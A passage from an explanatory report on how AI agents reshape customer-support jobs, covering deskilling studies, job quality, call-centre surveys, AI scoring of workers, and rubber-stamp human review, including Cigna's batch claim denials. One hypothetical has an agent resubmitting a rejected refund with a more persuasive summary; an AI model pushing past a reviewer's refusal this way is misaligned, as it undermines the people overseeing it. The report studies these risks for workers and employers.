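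Bainbridge also mentioned that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience from their normal work, an exception that matters for support desks. Salesforce's agents left 37% of conversations unresolved, so a representative who takes escalations from such a system gets more practice with hard cases than before. The argument about skill loss applies better to a reviewer who approves refunds all day and rarely settles one. It will also apply to escalation staff if agents improve so much that each person sees some kinds of problem only a few times a year.

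### Losing a skill, never learning it, or no longer using it

"Deskilling" can mean losing a skill, never learning it, or having skilled tasks removed from the job. A claims handler with fifteen years' experience may get worse at reading medical invoices after an agent has read them for a year, and a new handler may never learn to read them. If the employer takes invoices out of the job and later gives them back, handlers may have to read them before they have regained the skill.

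Removing skilled tasks can hurt workers even if they keep their skills. Bainbridge observed that people whose job is reduced to monitoring lose status, and may insist on high pay as the last sign of that status. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought part of the value of a skill was knowing that one could take over if necessary.

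### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence on experts comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

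The researchers compared procedures that doctors did without AI before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Rates fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

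Because this was an observational study, something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. The main alternative explanation is a heavier workload. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. Osmani also asked whether anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had merely changed their habits. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

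Another reason for doubt is that the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they used the software, fewer than they had found before it was introduced. In 20 earlier randomised trials, software of this kind raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Something else, such as workload, may have lowered detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the software's apparent benefit may partly come from making up for a loss it caused.

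The doctors also still did 648 of the 1,382 later procedures without AI, so the decay through disuse that Bainbridge described is an unlikely explanation. A habit of waiting for the software's marks is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change, so the doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous growths.

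Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether such a loss lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
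|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rates barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but their final rate was no better than their first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a true fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experts.

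Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after AI is withdrawn. Such a recovery would not help most support desks, which will keep their agents and need representatives who can decide a case unaided during a normal workday.

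*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study's researchers don't consider the matter settled. They replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". On this view, a doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths can spend more on exposing the hidden parts of the bowel. This shift is dangerous only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That reasoning applies to software that takes over one part of a procedure, but when an AI agent handles a whole refund, the representative has no other part of that case to spend the saved effort on.

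### Programmers who learned with an assistant

The clearest experiment on learning involved programmers, not frontline workers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people to complete two short tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the group given the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

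The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for people with the assistant, and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Some of these errors involved the same concepts as the quiz.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as people without AI. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find or fix their errors, were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, at 24%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may have asked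 better questions and would have learned more anyway.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience of programming, so they were beginners only with this library. They spent about an hour on the experiment, and their jobs didn't depend on what they learned. The experiment is good evidence that people can finish a task without learning it, but it can't show that they would still be behind after six months at work. Shen and Tamkin reasonably predict, but did not test, that AI agents would reduce learning further, because users don't even have to think of questions.

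Some of Anthropic's own staff share this worry. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose them by relying on Claude. One employee worried less about working without AI than about no longer being able to use it safely. A senior engineer, who had learned to recognise a right answer by programming "the hard way", said they would have worried more as a junior.

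These are perceptions, since Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The fears come from the interviews, and the company doesn't report how many people shared them. The staff weren't anonymous to their employer, which sells the product, so some may have withheld complaints.

### What happened when the AI stopped working

Evidence from real support work is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 representatives who handled chats for a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. An AI tool suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers check whether the representatives had learned from it or merely depended on it.

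When the tool failed, representatives' chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before they had it, whereas dependence on the tool should have made them longer. Representatives were hardly faster than they had been originally if they lost the tool a month after getting it, but they were faster if they lost it after three months. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during a failure, however long they had had the tool.

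The researchers couldn't see whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, so some representatives may have given quicker but worse answers. The estimates are also imprecise. The tool rarely failed, and its failures may have coincided with unusual chats, which might explain why people seemed to save more time without it than with it. But representatives who ignored the suggestions also gained three months' ordinary experience and got no faster, so learning from the tool remains the best explanation for the shorter chats.

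The quality of the most skilled representatives' chats fell slightly with the tool, yet they followed more and more of its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these representatives may have seen little point in writing an excellent reply when an adequate one was ready. Osmani suspected a similar change of habit in the Polish doctors.

### Why advice teaches more than replacement

A representative with an advising tool reads the complaint, forms some idea of the answer, compares it with the tool's suggestion, chooses a reply and sees how the customer reacts. The representatives in this study followed 38% of suggestions on average, and in 30% to 40% of chats the tool offered none, so they still had to think for themselves.

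An AI agent removes most of these steps. The representative never sees the small refunds and judges the larger ones from a summary, without having to work out which facts matter.

The gain from such a tool also depends on the quality of earlier training. Before the software company had its tool, managers reviewed a few of each person's chats every week and often just told people to work faster. Specific advice during a chat was a large improvement, and a company with good coaches would probably gain less.

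Two trials from outside the workplace fit this explanation. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which about a thousand secondary-school students studied mathematics. Those who practised with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In the other trial, AI evaluated and guided 968 people's attempts at empathic communication, a skill that support representatives need to calm upset customers. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person into about the top sixth.

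The two trials involved different groups of people, who were taught different things, so who did the work may not fully explain the contrast. The review calls that explanation plausible but not directly established.

Even the colonoscopy software may help beginners, since it points out possible growths but leaves the doctor to examine them. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software later scored better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

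Workers don't necessarily learn from a tool that advises them. The programmers who let the assistant write everything learned little, though they could have asked it to explain its answers. Representatives who paste in every suggestion without reading it would probably learn just as little.

### Where will the next exception handlers learn?

Easy cases also train beginners. After a few hundred refunds for broken lamps, a new representative knows the order system and the returns policy, and has seen enough ordinary claims to notice an unusual one. If an AI agent handles those refunds, the beginner's first case may be one the agent failed to settle, with a customer who is already annoyed. The less skilled salespeople in the telemarketing experiment struggled in a similar position.

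A company may not notice this loss of skill for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. Many of today's reviewers also learned their job before agents arrived. If they catch plenty of errors when a company tests them now, the result reflects training that the company may no longer provide.

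Suppose a department needs 20 people who can handle exceptions, and each takes two years to train. If a quarter of them leave every year, the department has to replace five a year. If half of all beginners leave before they finish training, it has to recruit ten a year and will have about 15 in training at any time. Before agents took over the easy cases, those 15 covered their wages by handling them. Now the company has to pay them mainly to learn, and a competitor that trained nobody can hire them afterwards.

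If the department recruits nobody, its team of 20 exception handlers will shrink to about 11 after two years and six after four. That is harmless only if agents reduce the number of exceptions just as quickly. The many customer service departments with hiring freezes are in effect assuming that this will happen.

Beginners also learn by asking colleagues. At Anthropic, employees now ask Claude first about many things they once asked a colleague. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. AI may therefore do some of the teaching that colleagues used to do, at least for people who know what to ask.

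A company could also give beginners some cases that the agent could have handled, or have them practise on old ones. Support desks have thousands of closed cases, including ones that the agent got wrong, and can add new kinds of mistake as they appear. This gives them an advantage over Bainbridge's plants, where nobody could simulate an unforeseen fault.

The content of the training matters too. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. An AI agent already follows the refund procedure, so a beginner who learns only the procedure will be least prepared for the cases the agent hands over to a person.

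### Do the old skills still matter?

Some Anthropic engineers think the worry about losing skills is misplaced. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most no longer need to know how. One engineer objected that people who fear "getting rusty" assume coding will go back to the way it was. On a support desk, the equivalent claim would be that reviewers need to know how AI agents fail and when to step in, but not how to process a refund.

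Supervisors no longer need some skills, such as quickly counting the days in a return window. But in the Taobao refund chat, the worker found the missing service fee by looking into the refund, as workers did before agents existed. Reviewers need to know the right answer, or at least how to find it. Programming skill also seemed to help in *Looks Fine to Me*, while frequent use of AI agents didn't seem to.

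The comparison with older programming tools also has a weakness. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, and programmers rarely have to check its output. An AI agent may handle 99 refunds correctly and misread the hundredth, which is why companies pay reviewers. If agents became as dependable as compilers, the old skills would no longer matter, but companies wouldn't need many reviewers either.

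Another engineer admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. The Norwegian trial is consistent with that for experts, but beginners who never learned the job have no skills to recover.

The argument that supervisors need new skills is stronger where agents make better decisions than people. Bainbridge pointed out that if a company automates decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, it can't expect a person to check each one, only to judge whether the results are broadly acceptable. Supervisors would then need to know how to sample cases and tell a real rise in complaints from a chance one, skills closer to a quality analyst's training than a representative's.

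A company can find out which skills its reviewers need by giving the same cases, some with known errors, to people who used to do the job by hand and to people hired directly as reviewers. If both groups catch the same number of errors of each important kind, the company can stop teaching the old job.

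## Are the redesigned jobs better or worse?

Workers who take over from AI agents mostly say their jobs are worse, with harder cases, angrier customers and closer monitoring. Workers whose AI takes notes and looks things up are happier with the AI, but they still do the original job. There is little research on people who spend the day approving an agent's actions. Much of the evidence comes from unions, or from companies that sell AI or advice about it, and it often mixes the effects of AI agents with those of staffing cuts and surveillance.

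### What makes a job good?

Work design theory, a branch of psychology, deals with the features of a job that keep people motivated and healthy. *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) distinguishes a job's resources, such as autonomy and feedback, from its demands, which require sustained effort.

*The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts these features into five groups. Good work is stimulating, with variety and problems to solve. It offers mastery, meaning that people know their role and find out how well they are doing. It gives them autonomy over what they do, when and how. It is relational, including support from colleagues and contact with the people who benefit from the work. Its demands are tolerable. Parker and Knight surveyed 573 workers three times and found that each group of features predicted later job satisfaction, either directly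 or indirectly, for example through finding the work meaningful. The model leaves out pay and job security, which matter at least as much to many workers.

On these criteria, approvers and exception handlers have nearly opposite problems. The table shows what one would expect from their tasks.

| | Approver | Exception handler |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Low, because the same question keeps returning | High, with few routine cases |
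| Feedback | Rarely learns whether a decision was right | Sees the customer's reaction, but may get a bad rating for the agent's mistakes |
| Autonomy | Answers a question that someone else wrote | Decides the whole case within company rules |
| Social contact | Little contact with customers | Constant contact, often with annoyed customers |
| Workload | Easy decisions, possibly hundreds a day | Long and difficult cases |
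| Security | Weak, because the company can raise the agent's limit | Better, but depends on how quickly agents improve |

An approver's job may therefore be too empty and an exception handler's too demanding. Higher pay could make up for some of this, but employers don't necessarily pay more for harder cases. Taobao, for example, paid its workers no quality bonus when they took over a failing chat from the agent.

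Factory research suggests that jobs consisting only of monitoring are also bad for people. Parker and Grote cite a 1990 study by Wall, Corbett and colleagues of operators of automated machine tools. Operators had higher well-being when they could fix problems themselves than when they only monitored the machine and left problems to specialists. The machines also performed better when operators could fix problems, especially when problems were frequent. A support desk creates a similar division when one person watches the agent and passes every difficulty to an escalation team, so the watcher's job isn't necessarily a good one even if it is quieter than the escalation team's.

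### Does AI take the dull tasks?

Employers promise that AI will remove the tedious tasks and leave the rewarding ones. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks they knew well, for example on whether the task made them happy or let them decide how to do it. A language model then rated 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. The researchers used a patent-based index to identify the tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up.

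Those tasks scored higher on happiness, freedom and creativity than tasks AI was unlikely to affect, which involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationship building. When the researchers used only the human ratings, all seven differences remained except the one for creativity. The model's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale, slightly more than workers differed from one another.

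The study covers tasks in many occupations, including design and research, so it doesn't show that support representatives enjoy processing refunds. Ranjit and colleagues also didn't observe any job before and after AI arrived. The result for emotional work is more relevant to support desks, because representatives say this is the work AI leaves them. Helping an upset customer can be the most meaningful part of their day, but it is less rewarding if the customer is upset about the company's own AI.

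### The Korean call centre survey

The most widely quoted figure on how call centre workers feel about the change comes from South Korea. The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026) reports that 60.8% of call centre workers said their conditions had worsened after the introduction of "digital technologies, including AI". Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, gives the same percentage but mentions only AI. Both figures come from one survey of 168 workers, some of them at centres without AI, which the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions conducted between September and November 2025.

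Lee's percentages suggest that the sample was split into groups of 130 and 38. No whole number of people out of 168 gives 60.8%, but 79 out of 130 does, and a group of 130 also fits the shares Lee reports for AI-related complaints and for consultation. The other 38 were probably the workers without AI, and nine of them would make up the 23.7% who expected AI to improve conditions. If so, the high hopes and bad experiences that Lee contrasts came from different people.

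With a random sample of 130, the true share could plausibly be from 52% to 69%, still a majority. A bigger concern is that workers with grievances may have been more likely to take part if the federation found respondents through its own branches. The wording is also broad, so "digital technologies" could include monitoring software that has nothing to do with AI agents.

Workers reported an average of 10.08 complaints a day after AI arrived, up 18% from 8.55. Customers had not necessarily become angrier, because representatives who get fewer routine calls would hear more complaints anyway. But 63.1% of workers had received a new kind of complaint, about the AI itself. The institute also surveyed 706 people who had used AI at call centres, and 54.2% were dissatisfied while 18% were satisfied.

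The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* adds that workers in the 168-person survey took fewer but longer calls each day after AI arrived. A loan consultant at Hana Bank told the newspaper that daily calls had fallen from about 200 to between 120 and 130, while their average length had doubled or tripled. Even 120 calls at twice the old length take 20% more time than 200 calls used to. The consultant must therefore have had long gaps between calls before, have a longer working day now, or be overestimating the change. Lee quotes a complaint that post-call work takes an extra hour after shifts, which supports the longer-day explanation. According to the consultant, management noticed only that each person was taking fewer calls and concluded that it needed fewer people.

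Only 1.5% of respondents, which would be two people out of 130, said management and workers had consulted each other before the AI arrived. A representative with twenty years at KB Kookmin Bank learned about the bank's AI by phoning its call centre, after customers kept asking whether they were talking to a human. The lack of consultation also created avoidable work, which an experienced representative could have warned the bank about. The AI sent customers messages about minor matters, such as dormant accounts, on Mondays, when the lines were already busiest, and customers called to ask about them.

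### Customer anger and "patchwork labor"

Emotional labour is the effort of controlling one's feelings or showing the feelings a job requires. Representatives did a lot of it before AI, but AI has added new causes. A credit card company's representative told the Korea Times that about one call in four now begins with a complaint about the AI. Another, who works for the tax service, sometimes can't understand the record of a customer's conversation with the AI and has to ask the customer to explain again, which makes the customer angrier.

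Some callers mistake human support representatives for chatbots, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Landymore in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*. One representative said that callers "just end up yelling at me and hanging up," which leaves no chance to solve their problem, however good the representative's judgement.

These are individual accounts, and the people most affected may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. In the Taobao experiment, the software flagged the customer's mood in 9% of the chats that began with the agent. Taobao's workers had few of these chats, so a representative whose entire queue came from an agent would meet such customers far more often than they did.

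Kim Ae-ra, a researcher at the Korean Women's Development Institute, calls the work that AI leaves to people "patchwork labor." AI splits a job into small tasks and does some of them, and workers have to fill the gaps and join the pieces. In care work, for example, software can check whether a patient has taken their medicine, but someone still has to listen to the patient's complaints and offer comfort. Kim thinks this leaves people with a more concentrated load of emotional and complicated work.

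Redesigned jobs can include new kinds of work as well as a harder mix of cases. A bank representative said calls from customers' own AI assistants rose within two weeks from about one a week to two or three a day. These assistants offer to verify the customer's identity, which the bank can't allow. After a long explanation, one asked the bank to call the customer instead, and the representative did so while other calls waited. The representative would get little credit for this work under performance measures based on the number of calls.

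The Korea Times leaves open whether employers recognise or pay for such work. It also points out that women hold most customer service and care jobs, so they would do most of the unpaid patching.

### Less typing, more correcting

Accounts of AI improving these jobs deserve the same scrutiny. AP News' *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025) describes Armen Kirakosian, a representative in Athens who found the work frustrating when he started nearly ten years earlier. He no longer writes notes or clicks through many menus, and he often has a customer's full profile in front of him before saying hello. This is a real improvement for one person, but it comes from an AI assistant that works alongside him while he still handles the calls himself.

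Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes similar benefits among customer service workers in India who used an earlier generation of software. Automatic data entry reduced eye strain and injuries to their wrists and hands. But the software also diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions, so the work became less challenging. Many workers at the sites studied welcomed this, but many others missed the challenge.

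How much say workers had over the software's suggestions also affected how they felt. Some employers in India let representatives ignore the suggestions, while others expected them to comply almost always. Representatives in both groups had seen the software make mistakes, but those who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave.

*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of AI both easing a job and adding new burdens to it. It draws on interviews with 13 representatives at a Chinese power company's call centre, where AI transcribed calls and filled in forms. Representatives could scroll back through the transcript, so they no longer had to remember an address or type while a customer spoke quickly. When one representative's headset failed mid-call, they continued by reading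 the customer's words on the screen.

The same tool also created work. It displayed phone numbers in fragments, so representatives had to enter them by hand, and it sometimes stopped transcribing ten or fifteen minutes into a long call. Its summaries were wordy and didn't use the company's standard terms. One representative said it might have been faster to type a summary themselves than to trim the tool's version. The software also wrongly flagged loud voices as bad moods, and most representatives ignored those warnings.

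The representatives in the study were generally positive about the assistant, but Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether it reduced or increased psychological strain overall. Three of the researchers worked for the power company, which may have made some representatives less willing to criticise the assistant.

The telemarketing experiment gives better support for the claim that people enjoy having more problems to solve, but only for the more skilled salespeople. An average satisfaction score for the whole team could have hidden how differently their less skilled colleagues felt.

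### Translators who became editors

Translators have faced this kind of change for longer than call centre workers have. In post-editing, they correct a machine's draft instead of writing each sentence, and are often told to leave any wording that is good enough. People who became translators because they liked writing may feel that they have become proofreaders. They may also find it monotonous to correct the same clumsy phrasing page after page.

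Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing because the machine draft is supposed to save time. Suppose a translator earns ten cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, which makes $40 an hour. At six cents a word for post-editing, the translator has to correct about 667 words an hour to earn the same. With a good draft, the translator might correct 800 words an hour and earn $48, but with a poor one, might correct only 500 and earn $30. Translators therefore earn less when the software makes more mistakes, even though the agency usually chooses the software.

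The same could happen to a claims handler paid per case, though not immediately to one on a salary, who would instead face a higher daily target. In translation, it is also hard to separate the effect of becoming an editor from the effect of cheaper competition, because machine translation would have lowered prices even if no translator had agreed to edit its output.

Partnership on AI found a similar mixture of relief and frustration among workers in sub-Saharan Africa who outlined objects in images and videos to train AI systems. New software drew most of the outlines, and the workers corrected them. A strong majority preferred this to doing everything by hand, and some felt less tired at the end of a shift. But when the software was inaccurate, many would rather have done the whole task themselves. Finding and fixing each error felt unnatural and painstaking. These workers were testing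 the software and had no strict targets, so they had more reason to be patient with it than a translator correcting a poor draft on a deadline.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Checking itself can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a BCG study of 1,488 American workers at large companies and defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. According to ITPro, workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

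Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry" fatigue. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Many of them were early adopters, and some were known as high performers, so a lack of enthusiasm doesn't explain their fatigue.

According to Particle News, a news aggregator, people who did a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did less. It also reports that 34% of workers with brain fry wanted to leave their job, compared with 25% of the others, and that workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, but less so beyond that.

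The survey doesn't establish that oversight caused these differences. Having too much work may lead a person both to adopt more AI tools and to become exhausted. The 14% also includes workers who felt this way only once, because the question was whether they had ever felt it. BCG's favourable result doesn't establish causation either. daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents* reports that using AI for repetitive tasks "reduced burnout by 15%", but people with less burnout may have more energy to learn how to hand such tasks over.

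The study is at most a warning about frontline work. ITPro reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, followed by human resources at 19% and software development at 18%. These workers often choose how many tools to run and can switch them off. An approver who answers yes-or-no questions from one agent has much less to keep track of, and boredom may be the greater risk. A representative who monitors several live chats while answering other customers is closer to the people BCG describes, but can't close a chat just because they feel foggy.

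### AI that scores the representatives

Many call centres that use AI to answer customers also use it to judge their staff. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call centre workers in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of workers had their voices constantly recorded. Such recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software tries to detect emotion in a call, but the figure doesn't measure how many workers received AI scores.

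Supervisors used to assess a few of each worker's calls. Software can assess all of them, so scores should depend less on luck. But union representatives at eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that some scores had dropped without explanation, and many suspected that the software penalised certain accents. Korean workers described similar problems to the Korea Times, including a system that deducted points because it mistook the number 18 for a swear word.

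The union representatives say the scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For someone with a £300 monthly bonus, that would be up to £120. If a score depends partly on the customer's tone, a worker who takes over angry customers from an AI agent could lose money for doing the hardest job.

Pannini and Benassi found in interviews that workers were less hostile to the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. They don't give a figure for the difference. The finding is plausible because an appeal gives workers some control and may teach them what the company wants. But employers who allow appeals may also treat people better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

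Surveillance would be a problem at a call centre even without AI agents. Parent-Rocheleau (2025), in *The perils of algorithmic management for work design*, reviews research on software that makes management decisions and finds mostly negative effects on workers. Management itself also appears to matter. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), in *Making call center jobs better*, associate lower stress with more control over how to talk to customers and with monitoring used to help workers improve rather than to punish them. They associate higher stress with experiencing or fearing outsourcing. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, argue that studies of algorithmic management should focus less on technology, because relationships with managers also shape workers' experience.

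These influences are hard to separate in accounts of today's call centres. *Contested Automation* (2026), an article about how unions respond to the harm that technology does to job quality, treats automating algorithms and AI together. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), the researcher Sean O'Brady says that workers get more angry callers and harder calls because AI systems take the simple requests. O'Brady also reports that many workers are on medication and that more are taking stress leave. But the same workers are constantly monitored, and O'Brady explains that managers can search transcripts for mistakes by someone they want to dismiss. The stress leave may therefore be due to hard calls, job insecurity, or both.

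### The effect of staffing cuts

The Korea Student Aid Foundation, a public body that administers student loans, introduced automated calls to customers and then planned to cut its call centre staff from 199 to 148. Bizhankook's *'Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs'* reports that the plan appeared only seven months after the system was fully in use. The remaining staff would be as busy as before if AI had removed about 26% of the work, but each would have 34% more to do if it had removed none.

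The foundation reported that AI handled 91.5% of customers in calls about overdue loans without human involvement. Representatives also answer calls from customers, so we can't tell from this figure how much of their total work disappeared. They said their workload had risen as the organisation sent many other kinds of tasks to the call centre. The foundation also planned to move the remaining jobs from Seoul to Daegu, which workers saw as pressure to resign. A worker there who says the job got worse after AI arrived could be referring to any of these changes.

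Staffing cuts probably don't explain all the dissatisfaction in Korea. 백 (2026), in *AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데*, reports a survey of companies that had adopted AI in customer service. Only 18% had cut staff, while 29% had hired and 45% had moved people to other work. Yet most workers in the trade union survey felt their conditions had worsened. However, the two surveys covered different workplaces, and an employer that moves people to other work can leave a support desk short-handed without counting this as a cut.

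Workers can also feel less secure without any layoffs. Asia Business Daily's *52% of Office Workers Say "Hiring Decreased After AI Introduction"* (2026) reports that more than half of 1,000 Korean office workers surveyed thought their companies were hiring less since AI arrived. Their workload had stayed the same or increased. In Britain, a technology workers' union collected accounts from people in jobs ranging from customer support to research. According to PyTorchKR's summary, *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (2026), the union concluded that AI rarely removes work and more often redistributes and intensifies it. Contributors to a union inquiry aren't a random sample, but their accounts are consistent with the Korean survey.

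A company could separate these effects by giving an AI agent to some randomly chosen teams while keeping staffing, targets and monitoring the same across all teams. If only the teams with the agent became unhappier, the agent would be the likely cause. The Taobao experiment came close to this design, but its results cover the chats and the customers, not how the workers felt.

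## How can real review be told from a rubber stamp?

An approval record doesn't show whether anyone examined the case, because a reviewer who studied it and one who never opened it leave the same name and timestamp. A review is real, rather than a rubber stamp, only if the reviewer examined the output and had a fair chance of stopping it if it was wrong. A company can check whether the job gives reviewers that chance, and can plant known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Approval rates and review times are easier to collect, but they are of little use except in extreme cases.

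### Five conditions

A reviewer needs enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Suppose an AI agent proposes a $180 refund for a lamp that the customer says arrived broken, and a representative must decide whether to approve it.

In ten seconds, the representative can read the agent's summary but can't open the order and compare it with the returns policy. More time doesn't help if the approval card shows only the agent's conclusion, "damage confirmed", and not the photo. Even with the photo and plenty of time, a representative may not know that this lamp comes in two pieces that the customer has to screw together.

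A company can take away a representative's authority to refuse without changing the job description. The "reject" button may only return the case to the same agent, which resubmits it with a more persuasive summary, or a supervisor may routinely reverse rejections. A company can also penalize refusals without any manager asking for more approvals. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, a representative with a daily target falls behind with every refusal.

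In all these situations, the log shows a refund with human approval. When the photo is missing, doubling the time for each card slows the rubber-stamping without making it a real review.

Someone who has all five can still miss an error because the agent is usually right. That person has still reviewed the case, which a representative without the photo could not do.

### 300,000 denials at Cigna

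The clearest precedent involves software much older than AI agents. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to do these reviews, were signing rejections in batches.

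Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It uses a list that pairs each test or procedure with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If a claim's diagnosis doesn't match the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. The director's signature approves the denial, so refusing to sign would mean paying the claim. Former employees told ProPublica that directors signed without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

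According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work in total. One director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if the director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, he or she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

A thorough review would have defeated the purpose of the PxDx system. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would let it reject more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

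Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, did appeal. He had unexplained bone pain, and Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he would be unlikely to have one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The software could establish that his diagnosis didn't match the list, but not whether his symptoms justified the test.

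We can't infer from one case how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it was designed to prevent unneeded or even harmful care. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received their care before the review.

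### What the lawsuit has established

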